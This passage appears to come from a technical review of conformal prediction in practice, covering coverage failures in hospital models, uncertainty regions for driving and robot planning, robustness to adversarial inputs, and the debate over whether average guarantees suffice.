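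Errors at different hospitals can also cancel. If coverage of a group is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%. With logistic regression, separate calibration reduced the largest group error by 1.8 points when You et al. averaged coverage over hospitals first, but by only 0.7 points when they measured the error within each hospital. A hospital that buys such a system should not assume that the pooled figure describes its own patients.

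Coverage can also fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports coverage of 22–25% against a 90% target when kidney-disease models moved from a small public dataset to hospital records. One model's prediction sets each contained a single label, which made them look precise, but roughly three quarters of these labels were wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that the coverage guarantee also fails for medical images when the mix of diagnoses changes. It recommends weighting the calibration data to match the mix in the hospital's past records.

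### Driving and robot planning

An autonomous vehicle's planner typically draws a region around the predicted position of each car or pedestrian and keeps the vehicle outside it. At ten predictions a second, or 36,000 an hour, 99% coverage allows 360 misses an hour on average. Most may be harmless, but the guarantee does not limit how large a miss can be or how many can occur together.

Guaranteeing coverage of a whole path is more useful but takes more data or a better score. For a path with 20 future steps, dividing a 1% error rate equally among the steps requires 99.95% coverage at each one, and so at least 1,999 calibration paths. Scoring each path by its largest error, after scaling each step by its typical error, reduces the minimum to 99. The calibration paths must come from separate encounters, because successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable with a new drive.

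Traffic also changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that the behaviour of other road users depends on a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. The method trains a generative model on data from different densities, then calibrates on synthetic data generated for the current density. The planner remained safe under a variety of shifts in a simulator. On a real road, the guarantee would depend on how accurate the synthetic data are and whether density accounts for everything that has changed.

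*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) instead enlarges the regions to allow for any shift within a chosen limit, as Cauchois and colleagues do. The controller checks the worst path inside the region against a formal safety rule, and a safety override takes over if that path would break the rule. A very wide region is then useful if the vehicle has a safe fallback, such as slowing down. But if the limit is generous, the override will interrupt often.

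### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can choose inputs after seeing how the system responds. Suppose each image has one correct label and a system's prediction sets miss it for 1% of images. An adversary who finds those images by trial and error and submits only them reduces coverage from 99% to zero. To choose a class of shifts that includes this one, the user would have to know in advance where the system fails.

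*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) describes this problem for software that detects AI-written text. If someone picks a human-written document after querying the detector, the document is no longer a random draw, and the limit on false accusations may not hold. The limit is also an average, so it doesn't protect subgroups such as non-native English writers, against whom detectors can be biased.

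There are better defences against small changes to an input, such as altered pixels that a person would not notice. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that such attacks can make a set miss the true label or become too large to be useful. To guard against a miss, the user needs a bound on how much an attack of a given size can change the score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and no allowed attack changes a score by more than 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 preserves the original coverage, because every true label that scored at most 0.8 before the attack scores at most 0.9 after it.

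Alternatively, the user can keep the smaller sets and calculate how much coverage an attack could remove. If 84% of true answers score at most 0.7 on unaltered inputs, coverage under attack is at least 84%. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) develops both approaches for neural networks whose slope has a known limit. The second approach bounds coverage for every attack size at once. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) surveys other methods, which add random noise to the input or formally verify the network. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), ordinary sets lost their coverage under attacks on a classifier of small photographs, while the robust sets kept it.

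Training the model on attacked examples may also help, but the evidence conflicts on how it affects the size of prediction sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that it makes them smaller, while *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites an experiment in which it made them larger, even on unaltered inputs.

All the robust guarantees assume a limit on the size of the change, but a reworded question to a language model has no natural limit of this kind. The guarantees also average over randomly drawn starting inputs, so an adversary can still choose an unaltered input whose prediction set misses the true answer.

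### Whether an average guarantee is enough

People who defend average guarantees can point to good results in use. The blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024), about a study of human decisions with prediction sets, reports that coverage fell only a little on images unlike the calibration data, while the accuracy of the model's first guess fell much further. A commenter on another post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), reports very good coverage on health insurance claims. This is only an anecdote, but the usual alternative, a model's own confidence score, has no guarantee.

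Monitoring strengthens this case because measured coverage is easy to interpret. The kidney-disease study recommends it as a warning signal, and it quickly reveals a collapse to 22% coverage. Four or more misses among ten patients would happen about 1% of the time at 90% coverage, but more than 99% of the time at 22%.

Critics reply that an average guarantee is easily misread. The post on medical decisions warns that people confuse a set computed from a patient's own data with a guarantee for that patient. Jessica (2024), in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, discusses Ben Recht's similar doubts about the value of average guarantees. The intensive-care results support the critics, since a hospital that checked only average coverage would have seen 89.5% and found nothing wrong.

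Monitoring is also slow for rare groups. Suppose coverage drops from 99% to 90% in a group that makes up one patient in a thousand. If the clinic raises an alarm at two misses, it needs 38 outcomes from the group to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. The same rule would raise a false alarm in about one check in 20 if coverage were still 99%. At 100 patients a day, it would take more than a year to see 38 members of the group. By then, the prediction sets would have missed the true outcome for about four of them, while the clinic's average coverage would have fallen by less than 0.01 percentage points.

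Group guarantees with monitoring are therefore reasonable when the records identify the dangerous cases, there are enough of those cases to calibrate on, and outcomes are known quickly. When the dangerous cases are defined by the outcome being predicted, as with patients who will die, the user can calibrate separately for each outcome. In the intensive-care data, this would have meant passing nearly two thirds of the patients to a doctor without a prediction.
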